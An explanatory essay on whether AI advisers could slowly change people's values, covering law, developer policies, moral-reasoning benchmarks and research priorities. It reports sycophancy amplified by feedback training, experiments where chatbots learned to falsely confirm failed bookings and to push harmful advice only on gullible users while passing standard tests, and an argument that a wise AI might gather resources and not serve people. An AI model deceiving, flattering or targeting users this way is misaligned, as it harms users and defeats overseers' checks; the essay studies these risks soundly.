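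Waiting periods slow down the decision rather than the conversation. Consumers in the European Union have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. That may be too short for changes of values, since the moral shifts that Lyu and colleagues measured lasted at least that long. The influence of a single conversation mostly faded in the British political experiments, so a wait of five to ten months before a large gift takes effect might outlast it, but not the influence of an adviser who talks to the teacher every day while she waits.

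A law would also have to name the decisions it covered. It could easily list wills, large gifts and any contracts to change religion. But people express most of their values in smaller ways, such as whom they visit and what they tell their grandchildren, and no waiting period could apply to those. Christiano was most inclined to restrict certain binding commitments that AI might make possible, such as ordering an AI to preserve one's present views forever. He acknowledged that this would be paternalistic, but it would leave people free to change their minds.

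The most drastic way to gain time is to slow down AI development. Dai thinks that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, at least one of several major risks will probably remain unacceptably high. His list includes manipulation by AI, the concentration of power, and the welfare of AI systems. A pause would give philosophers time to work on what a trustworthy guard would need to know.

The usual difficulty with a pause in development is that whoever breaks it gains an advantage over everyone who keeps it. Existing models would also stay in use, including small, freely available ones that people can train to persuade. The extra decades would help only if people spent them on the problem, and very few people worked on it in the years after Dai first described it.

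### What developers have promised

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need special precautions. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. Because the framework treats manipulation as a danger of misuse, a well-meaning adviser that slowly changed its users' values would be hard to fit into it. The harm in the case of one teacher's will would be far too small to reach the threshold.

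OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion in April 2025 from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, made persuasion one of four tracked dangers, and in 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk for the other three. When it dropped the category, OpenAI said it would deal with the problem through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse.

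The 2025 version tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Slow changes in values fit these criteria poorly because they are hard to measure and never instantaneous. They might be impossible to remedy, since people may not want their old values back, but this would be hard to show in advance.

Published rules for how models should behave come closer to covering the teacher. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its assistant from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. The constitution also treats any influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. Both documents address what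 Akbulut and colleagues call process harm, so a model can break the rules even if no one proves an injury.

These rules are hard to enforce. The company writes them, trains the model to follow them, and can rewrite them. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a violation, since they could spot selective emphasis only by comparing many conversations. And an adviser could pass all of these tests while honestly believing a bad argument.

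### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The main ban on manipulation applies only when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The system must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

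Suppose the fund had paid for the adviser and told it to deceive the teacher. She took a decision she would not otherwise have taken, so that part of the test is easy to meet. The harm is harder to establish. She does not think she has been harmed, and she loses no money while she is alive. A lawyer could argue that the hospital's patients were harmed, but the fund would answer that it helps far more people than the hospital does. A court would have to choose between her old values and her new ones, or find some harm that counts under both.

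The Act's preamble recognises that harms can accumulate over time, so slowness alone would not defeat the claim. The larger obstacle is that the ban concerns decisions and their consequences. If the adviser had changed what the teacher cared about but she had not yet acted on the change, she would have no harmful decision to complain of. There would also be no manipulative technique if the adviser had been honest.

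The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is broader in one respect. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce several large-scale risks from their most advanced models, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, and emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. A gradual change in the values of millions of users might qualify, if regulators counted values as beliefs and could show that the distortion was strategic. But signing is voluntary, and the code addresses risks to large populations or to people who make high-stakes decisions, so it gives individuals no remedy.

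China has aimed more directly at slow influence. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. Regulators' December 2025 draft told providers not to make emotional dependence or control over users' psychology a design goal, and not to use emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions. It also required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Rules like these can apply before anyone has suffered a measurable loss. However, they were written for companions and other services that imitate a human personality, so they might not cover an impersonal legal adviser. The draft also required training data to reflect "core socialist values", which shows that a government may protect people from companies' influence while being willing to influence them itself.

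None of these rules clearly covers a slow change of values that causes no measurable injury. A wider ban would be dangerous, because novels, sermons and good teachers also change people's values slowly, and officials would have to decide which changes were for the worse. It would be safer to require developers to look for such changes, for example by following a sample of users for a year and comparing their moral judgements with those of similar people who had not used the product. The public could then see any change and debate whether they wanted it while most people still held enough of their old values to object.

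## How well do AI systems understand human values, and does that protect people?

A developer would have to know people's values before it could find out whether its AI adviser was changing them. A system that understood human values very well might also take more care not to damage them. But "understanding" can mean several different abilities, and a system can have one without the rest. The retired teacher's adviser might predict what she would call wrong, act on her standards even when she would rather hear something else, help her work out what she thinks, or reason well about moral questions that are new to everyone.

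### How a system learns what people value

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from their words, choices or feedback. An early idea was to work from choices. If the teacher gives the hospital $50 every Christmas, a system might infer that she cares about its patients. But she may give because a neighbour collects the money and she would be embarrassed to refuse. Her donations look the same either way, so the system also needs some theory of when people act against their own values. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a system of this kind that would obey commands only in the sense of treating them as evidence of what a person wants.

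Today's chatbots pick up most of their knowledge of morality from the text they train on. Developers then shape their behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with that second model. Some developers also write down principles, as Anthropic did in Claude's constitution, and train the chatbot to follow them.

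Researchers once expected it to be much harder to get AI systems to understand human values. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that many thought someone would have to program a moral theory into a machine or find a mechanical equivalent of the way children learn right from wrong. Instead, training on text and ratings produced models that could discuss moral cases fluently, and the debate shifted to what they still lack.

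### What the models know

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models' moral knowledge by comparing their judgements with those people made in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot save everyone. Larger models agreed with people more closely. The improvement followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in size shrank the remaining disagreement by about the same proportion.

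*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found the opposite trend with a different test. Kirgis gave models from most major AI companies a questionnaire based on Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty and purity. The models' answers differed from those of a nationally representative sample of people, and the differences grew as models became more capable.

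Both results may be right, since choosing whom a car should spare involves a narrower range of concerns than answering the questionnaire. Both show how far models share people's judgements, not how well they can predict them. A model that gives little weight to loyalty may still accurately predict how much weight most Americans give it. But being able to predict what most Americans think would not be enough for the adviser to predict what the teacher thinks.

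A benchmark called MoReBench comes closer to testing knowledge. Chiu and colleagues (2025) had professional philosophers write a checklist for each of 1,000 dilemmas, listing the points a good analysis should cover. Models then wrote their own analyses, and an automated judge looked for those points. Even the best models missed many of them. Zhu and Lazar thought the comparison was unfair, because an essay that follows one line of argument leaves things out. They asked models to write checklists instead, as the philosophers had. The table shows how much of the philosophers' checklists each model covered on 100 dilemmas, with points weighted by importance.

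| Model | In its written analysis | In its own checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that researchers have underrated the models. They also argue that the philosophers were partly at fault, because 44% of the checklist items they wrote broke the benchmark's own rule that items should be general. Rewriting the checklists to follow that rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

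But the checklists of Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model, covered nearly as much as those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's leading models of 2025. Either the small model's moral knowledge nearly matches Gemini's, or the checklist test is easy to pass. A model might score well by listing many points that apply to almost any dilemma, such as considering everyone affected. The written analyses separated large models from small ones much more clearly, which suggests that choosing and weighing the considerations that matter is the harder skill.

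On 100 dilemmas picked to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that 11 models' checklists included and the philosophers' left out, against 2,542 for the reverse. However, GPT-5.4 helped to decide which points counted as missing, and its own checklists scored best by a wide margin. The count also doesn't show that the extra points were worth making.

Still, a current model can probably name most of the considerations a philosopher would raise about an ordinary dilemma. The teacher's adviser stopped mentioning the good reasons for leaving money to the hospital, even though it could almost certainly have listed them.

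### Knowing better and agreeing anyway

Models often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. The ELEPHANT benchmark of 2025 measures how much a model protects a user's "face", or wish to look good. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), 11 models did this 45 percentage points more than people did, on average. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models sided with whichever party was asking.

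Suppose two sisters have quarrelled over who should look after their mother, and each asks the same chatbot who is in the wrong. By that figure, nearly half the time the chatbot will tell each sister that she is right. When it does, it cannot be applying the same moral standard in both conversations, however well it knows the considerations on each side.

Irrelevant details also affect models' judgements. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which incidental emotional material shifted moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with a fairly clear answer. *Locating Sycophancy* reviews other research, which found that models reliably become more sycophantic when users simply state their opinion, while claiming to be an expert has almost no effect. Models also give way more readily to casual disagreement than to a formal critique. If the teacher asked her adviser to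 check her reasoning, her phrasing might determine its answer.

Human ratings are one likely cause. In 2023, Sharma, who later led the study of Claude conversations, and other colleagues found that five leading assistants were all sycophantic. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), the 2023 study also found that human raters tended to favour answers that matched a user's views over accurate ones.

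Training can turn a slight preference of this kind into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out the usual mathematics, in which the developer wants the chatbot to score highly with the model of human preferences while staying close to its original behaviour. A number β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the answers to some question are either flattering or honest, and flattering ones score higher by an amount δ. The best compromise between the two aims then changes the odds of a flattering answer like this:

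odds after training = odds before training × e^(βδ)

If raters prefer the flattering answer 62% of the time, the standard way of turning preferences into scores gives a δ of about 0.5. The table assumes that the chatbot flattered people in 20% of its answers before this training (odds of 0.25).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 65% |
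| 10 | 148 | 97% |

These figures are invented, and real answers are rarely either pure flattery or free of it. But they show that raters who only slightly prefer flattery can produce a chatbot that flatters almost everybody, if the developer trains it hard enough on their ratings.

### Would a helpful AI know to wait?

Shah's first claim in 2018 was that a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should help us understand our values and do nothing drastic and irreversible until we did. The checklist results support the part of this claim about what an AI can recognise. A model that can list what is at stake in most dilemmas can surely recognise that the teacher is unsure of her values and that a will is a serious matter.

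Dai never doubted that part, but he thought that helping people would be much harder, and there is very little evidence about how well current models do it. When Sharma and colleagues had Claude search for conversations that might distort people's values, one warning sign was an assistant giving a confident moral verdict when it could have helped the user clarify her own view. Their counts of apparent problems do not show how often an assistant helped someone understand herself better. Researchers could measure this by asking people to state their view after a conversation, presenting the best case against it some months later, and comparing the share who still held their view with the share in a group who had thought alone.

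A philosopher who works on AI safety described to Dai what good help from AI might look like. Obedient assistants, with no moral opinions of their own to act on, would map each question by setting out every position, the objections to it, the replies to those objections, and so on. Philosophers now spend whole careers working on small parts of such maps and make mistakes along the way, so this help could speed up their work enormously.

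Dai replied that the map would grow too fast for anyone to read. If every argument drew three replies, the tenth round alone would contain 59,049. Someone would have to choose which lines to follow, and that takes the good judgement people were hoping to get from the map. Philosophers who have read the same papers still disagree. Dai expected that many people would give up and let the AI tell them the answer, especially if new technology kept raising urgent questions.

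Avoiding irreversible acts is also hard, because whether an act can be undone depends on what matters. The teacher can change her will back next year, so by one standard nothing irreversible has happened. But waiting is also irreversible if the hospital would have used a gift this year to treat a patient who will otherwise die.

An AI unsure of our values could try to avoid anything that would be a permanent disaster under any plausible set of values. Dai thought this would work only if the AI was already fairly sure of our values. If each set of values ruled out a random tenth of the available actions, an AI respecting two sets would have 81% of its actions left, one respecting 20 would have 12%, and one respecting 50 would have about 0.5%.

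Real values overlap far more than this, since almost all of them condemn killing everyone. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, relies on that overlap in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He points out that it takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill people, escape from its developers' control or lie about its motives. When the answer is less obvious, the AI can often just ask. Shah's claim therefore looks sound for the most extreme acts.

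Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. He thinks that AI systems systematically manipulating people would be a permanent catastrophe, and that we understand poorly where manipulation begins. An AI could not always ask us, either, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. If the AI could tell that one wording would get a yes and another a no, its choice of wording might also decide the answer. For example, the teacher would probably agree to hear "the strongest case against your present view" but refuse to let a machine "try to change whom you care about", even though both could describe the same conversation.

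### Questions that are new to everyone

When an AI cannot ask people about a new case, it has to extend our idea of manipulation to that case by itself. Carlsmith calls this "human-like philosophy." People do it when they take a concept such as honesty, which they learned from familiar cases, and work out how it applies to an unfamiliar one, adjusting their instincts and general principles until the two fit. He says "human-like" because ethics may have no objectively correct way to do this. We might still want an AI to do it in the way we would accept after careful thought.

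Agreement between AI systems and people on familiar cases is weak evidence that the systems' understanding of human values will protect people. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* welcomes models' detailed grasp of human values but doubts that it would hold up under a powerful search. If a future Claude searched very hard for whatever seemed best to it, even small differences between its idea of good and ours could lead to a result people would hate.

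Carlsmith expects advanced AI to become capable of human-like philosophy eventually, because it will be better than people at most things. He worries more about whether it will be disposed to reason that way when it could reason in other ways. He also thinks we can leave many hard questions, such as how to settle space, until better AI can help. But we need to address manipulation before then, because the systems that help with those questions will already be able to manipulate the researchers.

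His proposals mostly extend current methods. Developers could train models on excellent examples of people applying a concept to a hard case in real life. They could use the fact that it is often easier to recognise good philosophy than to produce it. They could also let models reflect on their values in a controlled setting and study what they conclude.

Dai objected that this training would depend on slow and expensive human judgements, with nothing firmer to check them against. He did not think those judgements would be safe once a more capable system was trying to win the judges' approval. A model might seem philosophically competent but lack something important that nobody had thought to test. People also disagree so much about philosophy that many of their views must be wrong. A developer would have to impose one tradition on everybody or copy all of them, errors included, and Dai found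 neither acceptable. Another reader thought the world would already be absurdly dangerous if manipulation by such systems were a real problem, and wondered whether Carlsmith wanted to pause development but thought it was impossible.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger writing as a guest of Forethought, is more hopeful. They rate current models above most undergraduates at philosophy but somewhat below PhD students, and give odds of about 60% that people could in principle build an AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Their main reason is that people did not evolve to do philosophy either. We evolved to be generally clever and learned some philosophy as a result.

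The essay describes a plan from Carl Shulman in which developers would train several very capable systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test the systems on questions whose answers people can check, in science or forecasting, and then ask the best performer moral questions. This would give philosophy some of the testing that Dai says it lacks. But Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best way to forecast may not be the best way to do ethics, where a good reasoner with the wrong starting intuitions may stay wrong. Agreement among several systems would be encouraging only if they had not all learned the same mistakes from the same texts.

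Dai argued in 2025 that safety training might damage an AI's philosophy. The argument starts from the fact that philosophers have not settled what values are, so a careful reasoner should be unsure. Some possible answers conflict with complete loyalty to humans. For instance, if there are moral truths, perhaps an AI should follow them when people get them wrong. A careful AI therefore could not be certain that serving people was right. Dai thinks a wise person in this position would gather resources, avoid obvious moral disasters and wait for philosophy to make progress. By the same reasoning, a wise AI might do this for itself instead of serving us.

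No developer wants that, so training would discourage the reasoning that leads there. Dai suggests that the simplest result might be an AI that firmly believes morality is nothing more than what people want, because that belief is most compatible with obedience. The AI would have reached this view because training rewarded it, whether or not it is true.

One commenter replied that this assumes a single AI with a self and purposes of its own. Developers might instead build one system that studies philosophy without acting on it, another that plans on behalf of people, and simple tools that follow instructions. The commenter was unsure whether the conflict would return in another form.

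An AI's doubt about its values also looks like a weak reason for it to act independently. A junior doctor may suspect that a hospital rule is wrong and follow it anyway, because she could be mistaken and her colleagues need to rely on her. An AI that doubted its values would have the same reason to doubt its own judgement. But this comparison becomes less reassuring as AI improves because, as Dai notes, a system much better than people at philosophy would often be accepting correction from people who were wrong about very important things.

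Developers also have good reason to fear the opposite failure. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss the argument that evolution gave us our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true, so we have little reason to trust them. An AI convinced by this argument might abandon the human values it had learned. Dale and Saad suggest using such arguments as a test, because an alignment method that fails against them is unlikely to be complete. But a developer that passed the test by teaching its model to dismiss the argument without weighing it would have done just what Dai fears.

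Researchers could test for this damage now by asking a model, before and after alignment training, to judge pairs of arguments, one sound and one subtly flawed. Some pairs would be about what people owe one another, and others about whether an AI should serve people. If Dai is right, the training should make the model worse at judging the second kind in particular.

### Learning from people it has influenced

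Even a system that understood people perfectly might use that understanding against them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on approval from its own users instead of from paid raters. They began with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

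They tried four situations. In the first, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked a chatbot that gave it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging them. In the second, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without users seeing it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky for the first time, and the chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. In the fourth, users asked about politics, and the chatbot agreed with even their most extreme views.

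Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers ran the first situation again with a mixture of users. Only 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from information about their characters, and it encouraged them to take drugs while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original, presumably because the tests did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

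Attempts to fix the problem worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some situations, but in the booking situation the chatbot stopped lying and started talking people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

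Williams and colleagues also let a chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, but the result suggests that people can't reliably recognise a well-meaning adviser by its stated motives.

These experiments used simulated, sometimes unrealistic users and small models from 2024, with at most 27 billion parameters. Training over longer conversations became unstable and did not clearly increase the harm. The experiments therefore show what training on approval can produce, but not how often this happens in commercial products. The sycophancy results from larger models suggest that a milder form of this behavior is common.

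The chatbot succeeded with the gullible users because it could identify them. Similarly, an adviser that can predict which principles the teacher holds most firmly can also predict which argument will bypass them. It can use a list of what matters to her to help her think or to find her weak points. A better understanding of her values protects her only if the adviser is trying to protect her, and training on her approval may teach it to pursue a different goal.

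Her approval also becomes a worse guide as the adviser influences her. Carroll's earlier work with other colleagues proved that a system can gain by changing the person whose preferences it serves. An adviser can also change someone through a small, honest mistake. Suppose the teacher's concern for the far future starts at 20 on a scale of 100. Each week, the adviser mistakes her curiosity for agreement and overestimates her concern by 10 points. Its advice, suited to that estimate, moves her a fifth of the way towards it, or 2 points. After 25 weeks she is at 70. The adviser has never been more than 10 points wrong about her, so any check on how well it understood her current values would have found it fairly accurate.

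Comparing the adviser's estimates with a record of her values from before the first conversation would have revealed the drift. The developer could also wait until she had gone some months without moral advice before training on her ratings of it. These precautions would keep the adviser from treating her new values as independent evidence that its advice had been good.

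## Which problem is more urgent?

Suppose a charity can pay for one more AI safety researcher, who could work on getting AI systems to try to do what people want, teaching them what people value, or protecting people's values from manipulation. To choose, the charity has to ask how much is at stake in each problem (importance), how much would be lost by starting a year later (urgency), and how few people already work on it (neglect). A problem can rank high on one measure and low on another. For example, a leak that will ruin a house over thirty years is important, but it isn't urgent if any plumber could fix it in an afternoon.

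In the 2018 debate, "urgent" often meant a mixture of the three. Christiano thought someone could call motivation more urgent than how values change and still believe an additional researcher would do more good working on values.

### Christiano's estimate

Christiano put alignment first because of a rough calculation, and he did not think any simple argument could settle the matter. He saw a chance of more than one in three that AI would be "solidly superhuman" within 20 years. If that happened, he expected failures of alignment to destroy perhaps 20% of the total value of the future. The expected loss is then:

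⅓ × 20% ≈ 6.7% of the future's value

6.7% ÷ 20 years ≈ 0.33% a year

Christiano rounded this to 0.3% a year and thought the problem looked reasonably tractable. He thought influencing how society's values develop was perhaps ten times less cost-effective, though he put a question mark after that number. Dai took the gap to mean that bad changes in values would reduce the future's value by only about 2%. Christiano replied that he had been comparing what a given amount of work would achieve, not how much was at stake.

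The annual loss depends heavily on when superhuman AI is expected to arrive. It would double if superhuman AI were equally likely to arrive within ten years. But an earlier date doesn't help the charity choose between the two problems, because it makes delay more harmful for both. The dangers Dai described come largely from the same systems.

Christiano's 20% also concerns alignment in his narrow sense, so it is not evidence that teaching AI about human values is urgent. The two subjects overlap, since his definition of alignment includes making the phrase "what a person wants" clear enough for a system to aim at. But it does not include learning that a particular person prefers oranges to apples.

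### A chain of premises about values

Christiano called bad changes of values "drift", and he set out one version of the case for worrying about it:

1. People's values are very sensitive to changes in their surroundings.
2. Values can change fast, perhaps enough in one generation to halve the value of the future.
3. AI will speed up this change far more than it speeds up our understanding of how to prevent it. He gave this perhaps a 50% chance.
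4. A good understanding of drift would do a lot to prevent it.
5. Several generations' worth of change could happen before AI-assisted research makes today's understanding obsolete.
6. Today's understanding may be poor, and people could realistically improve it in time.

An obvious objection to worrying about drift is that values have always changed, and most of us are glad they did. Christiano saw several possible replies. Perhaps earlier changes were also losses, judged by the values people held beforehand. Perhaps people's values can withstand naturally occurring kinds of change, but not new kinds. Or perhaps we should accept past changes because we benefited from them, but need not accept future ones.

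He pointed out that every premise in such a chain has to be true, but he gave figures for only two. If all the premises were independent and the other four each had a 50% chance of being true, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5⁴, or about 1.6% of the future's value. If those four each had an 80% chance, it would be about 10%. His figure for misalignment was 20%, about thirteen times the first result and twice the second, so modest disagreements over each premise are enough to produce the tenfold gap or nearly remove it.

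Christiano had two main doubts about the case. First, he thought that people who care about drift already have a fairly good remedy once alignment is solved, because their AIs could protect them while they think. He granted that Dai had found faults in this plan, but he didn't think they were likely enough to do much damage in the time it takes the economy to double. Second, he thought most people do not care how their values change. Research on preventing drift would achieve little if nobody wanted to use it, and he expected that any attempt to make people care would run into many competing forces.

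Dai drew the opposite conclusion from people's indifference. If people don't much mind how their values change, the designers of AI systems will have more influence over those changes, so it matters more that designers know what they are doing. And if people care only a little, protection has to require little from them. He also thought it would be easier to convince a small number of designers than all of their users. This seems right, since many people who would never shop for a smoke alarm will leave one on the ceiling if it comes with the house. But a company that sets the default for how millions of people's values develop has much of the power that Dai feared.

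Christiano agreed that indifference makes influence easier, and that research could help the minority who care a great deal. He added that some of this influence is zero-sum, since one group's success in shaping values is another's failure.

### Twenty researchers and none

Dai thought the risk from badly motivated AI was comparable to the risk that well-motivated AI would corrupt people's values. He put each above 20% if superhuman AI came within Christiano's 20 years. When Christiano asked for the argument behind this, Dai said they had discussed it before without coming close to agreement. He didn't give a chain of premises, so his estimates are harder to check than Christiano's.

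His argument from neglect doesn't depend on that figure. As far as he knew, about 20 people were working full-time on AI motivation and nobody was working on value corruption. He suggested that if one risk is *X* times as large as another, it should have about *X* times as many people working on it. By that rule, even if the risk from value corruption was only a tenth as large as the risk from AI motivation, about two people should have been working on it.

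We can see why if we assume that the benefit of one more researcher equals the size of the risk divided by the number of people already working on it. This holds if each doubling of a field's staff achieves about as much as the last. In the table, misalignment has a risk of 20 and value corruption has a risk of 2.

| People on misalignment | People on corruption | Benefit of one more on misalignment | Benefit of one more on corruption |
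|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The tenfold difference in risk cancels out when ten times as many people work on the larger problem. With fewer than one in eleven researchers working on corruption, the next researcher should work on it too. The formula is undefined when nobody works on a problem, because it divides by zero, but Dai's point is clear without it.

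Christiano thought the rule was roughly right. He would adjust it for tractability, giving perhaps two to ten times as many people per unit of risk to problems that research can more easily solve. He said he would be happy with ten people on motivation for each one on value drift. He and Dai therefore differed by a factor of ten about the problem but largely agreed that the next step was to find the first two people. Christiano chose to stay with alignment himself partly because of comparative advantage, since he had spent years building up knowledge of one approach and could not easily pass that knowledge on.

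The rule may overrate a new field. The first person to work on a vague problem, with no methods or colleagues, may achieve less than the twenty-first person in an established field. The rule could also count neglect twice. Christiano's tenfold gap was in cost-effectiveness, and if he had already allowed for how few people worked on values, the charity should not adjust for this again by dividing by the number of staff.

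Current figures are poor. One rough, undated tally puts AI safety at about 1,100 full-time workers and $650 million a year, with less than 5% of the effort going to "epistemic resilience", which roughly means protecting people's ability to form sound beliefs. If the workers are divided in the same way, at most 55 people work on it, or one for every 19 others in AI safety. That ratio would more than cancel a tenfold difference in risk. But many of the others do not work on alignment, and probably few of the 55 study values.

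The tally probably also leaves out much of the research on persuasion at universities and AI companies, which has grown quickly. Dai once told psychologists that he would love to see evidence on how serious "human safety problems" really are. The 2026 experiments on moral judgement are a small start. Some researchers now study AI persuasion, but very few study lasting changes in what users care about.

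Supporters of other causes also say theirs are neglected. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill called the character of AI models one of the most important and most neglected influences on the future. By character he meant their personality and dispositions, which are closer to motivation than to defence.

### Later estimates

Dai later asked Christiano how much of the future's potential value would be lost because people failed to deliberate correctly, including by being persuaded of bad ideas and having their AIs make those ideas permanent. Dai's answer was well over half. Christiano guessed 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones.

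These figures cover more than manipulation, since people can talk themselves into bad ideas without being manipulated. But they add up to 20%, the same share that Christiano gave misalignment in 2018, and he had counted that loss only in cases where superhuman AI came soon. By his numbers, then, failures of deliberation were at least as important. Alignment could still deserve priority only if research could do more about it or was needed sooner. He described bad views becoming locked in as one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment.

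Dai wondered why Christiano expected nearly everyone to recover eventually. He had seen people close to him become certain that the 2020 American election had been stolen. One of them, whom he had trusted with much of his money, feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a COVID vaccine. These cases show that sensible people can go badly wrong, but they don't show that such people never recover.

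Another researcher, who put alignment first, gave Dai much more lopsided numbers. They guessed that misalignment was 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of most of what the future could hold. They also guessed that a piece of alignment work was ten times as likely to address the right problem but ten times as hard to produce. Those two factors cancel, so effort on alignment was worth about 100 times as much as effort on persuasion. When Dai asked whether this meant persuasion posed a risk of only one in a thousand, they said that was about right. Dai's own ratio between the two risks was between one and five.

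The researcher gave such a low number partly because people would have to choose to use AI for persuasion, defences would have to fail or go unused, and the result would have to be catastrophic. They also expected that discussing other dangers with many people, as they had discussed this one with Dai, would turn up 10 to 300 other risks that sounded equally plausible. These could not all be the decisive cause of a catastrophe, so each could have only a small share of the probability. A society that coordinated badly enough to let persuasion ruin it would also probably be ruined by something else, even if the persuasion problem were solved.

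That last reason is weaker if manipulation is itself a cause of bad coordination. A public that can still judge arguments may cope better with every other danger on the list. The researcher also admitted, before working out the numbers, that a result in favour of persuasion would probably make them distrust the numbers rather than change their mind. The hundredfold gap is therefore best read as a summary of a judgement they had already made. That gap would outweigh even a staffing ratio of 19 to 1, but Dai's gap would not.

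### Is manipulation further away?

Shah withdrew his remark that manipulation was a more distant problem, but the idea is plausible and others may hold it for better reasons. It could be true because manipulating people takes a more capable system than causing other kinds of harm does, because aligned systems will be available to stop it, or because society will make rules in time.

The experiments of 2026 suggest that manipulation does not need far more capable systems. AI already persuades people in text better than elite debaters do, and small, freely available models can learn to persuade well. The kind of manipulation that would matter most remains distant, or at least unproven. The measured changes in moral judgement were modest and concerned imaginary cases, and the effects on political opinion mostly faded within months. Someone worried about a permanent change in a whole society's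 values can still say that no system has come close to causing one.

Shah hoped that aligned systems would run most of the world, leaving few opportunities for manipulation, and that they would by default stop any they discovered. He wasn't sure whether a single unaligned system could get past them. But most of the chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued for one side because a researcher told them to, not because they had goals of their own, and many concealed this from the person they were talking to. Alice needs only a system that obeys her in the same way. The results with AI wardens are more encouraging for Shah, although the dishonest advisers in that test had not learned to evade the wardens.

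He also expected society to act in time. He argued that AI development was already under way and hard to stop, but that nobody had yet formed habits about what to use advanced AI for. The public tends to be cautious about new things, and people accept limits more easily when the limits apply to their future selves. For example, it is easier to put off a trip to Mars if you are about to get a hovercar. Dai asked whether the same reasoning would have worked before AI development was under way. People could have said then that alignment was not urgent because humanity would agree to stop in time.

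Some jurisdictions, including the EU and China, have since adopted rules, but none of these rules clearly covers a slow change in people's values. Meanwhile, asking an AI for moral advice has become ordinary. If Shah was right that norms are easiest to set before habits form, his argument is now a reason to act quickly.

Some of the research also can't wait. To find out whether AI advisers change people's values, researchers need to know what people valued before they started using them. Every year, fewer people have never used one, and researchers can't go back and interview the rest as they were before. Collecting this record would take a survey and some time, but it wouldn't require solving any philosophical problem first.

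### Which should come first?

The usual argument for starting with alignment is that protecting people's values will make little difference if a misaligned system takes control, and that if alignment succeeds, people will have capable help with the remaining problems. Christiano thought working out how to deliberate could easily wait until people were ready to do it, though he allowed that helping them avoid errors on the way might be more urgent.

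Someone who made a similar case to Dai relied on corrigibility, which means that people can correct an AI after building it and so may be able to leave the hard philosophical questions for later. But the same person warned that even if the AI had the right answers, public pressure could force its operators to replace them with wrong ones. Another participant replied that whoever makes the corrections then needs to be aligned instead.

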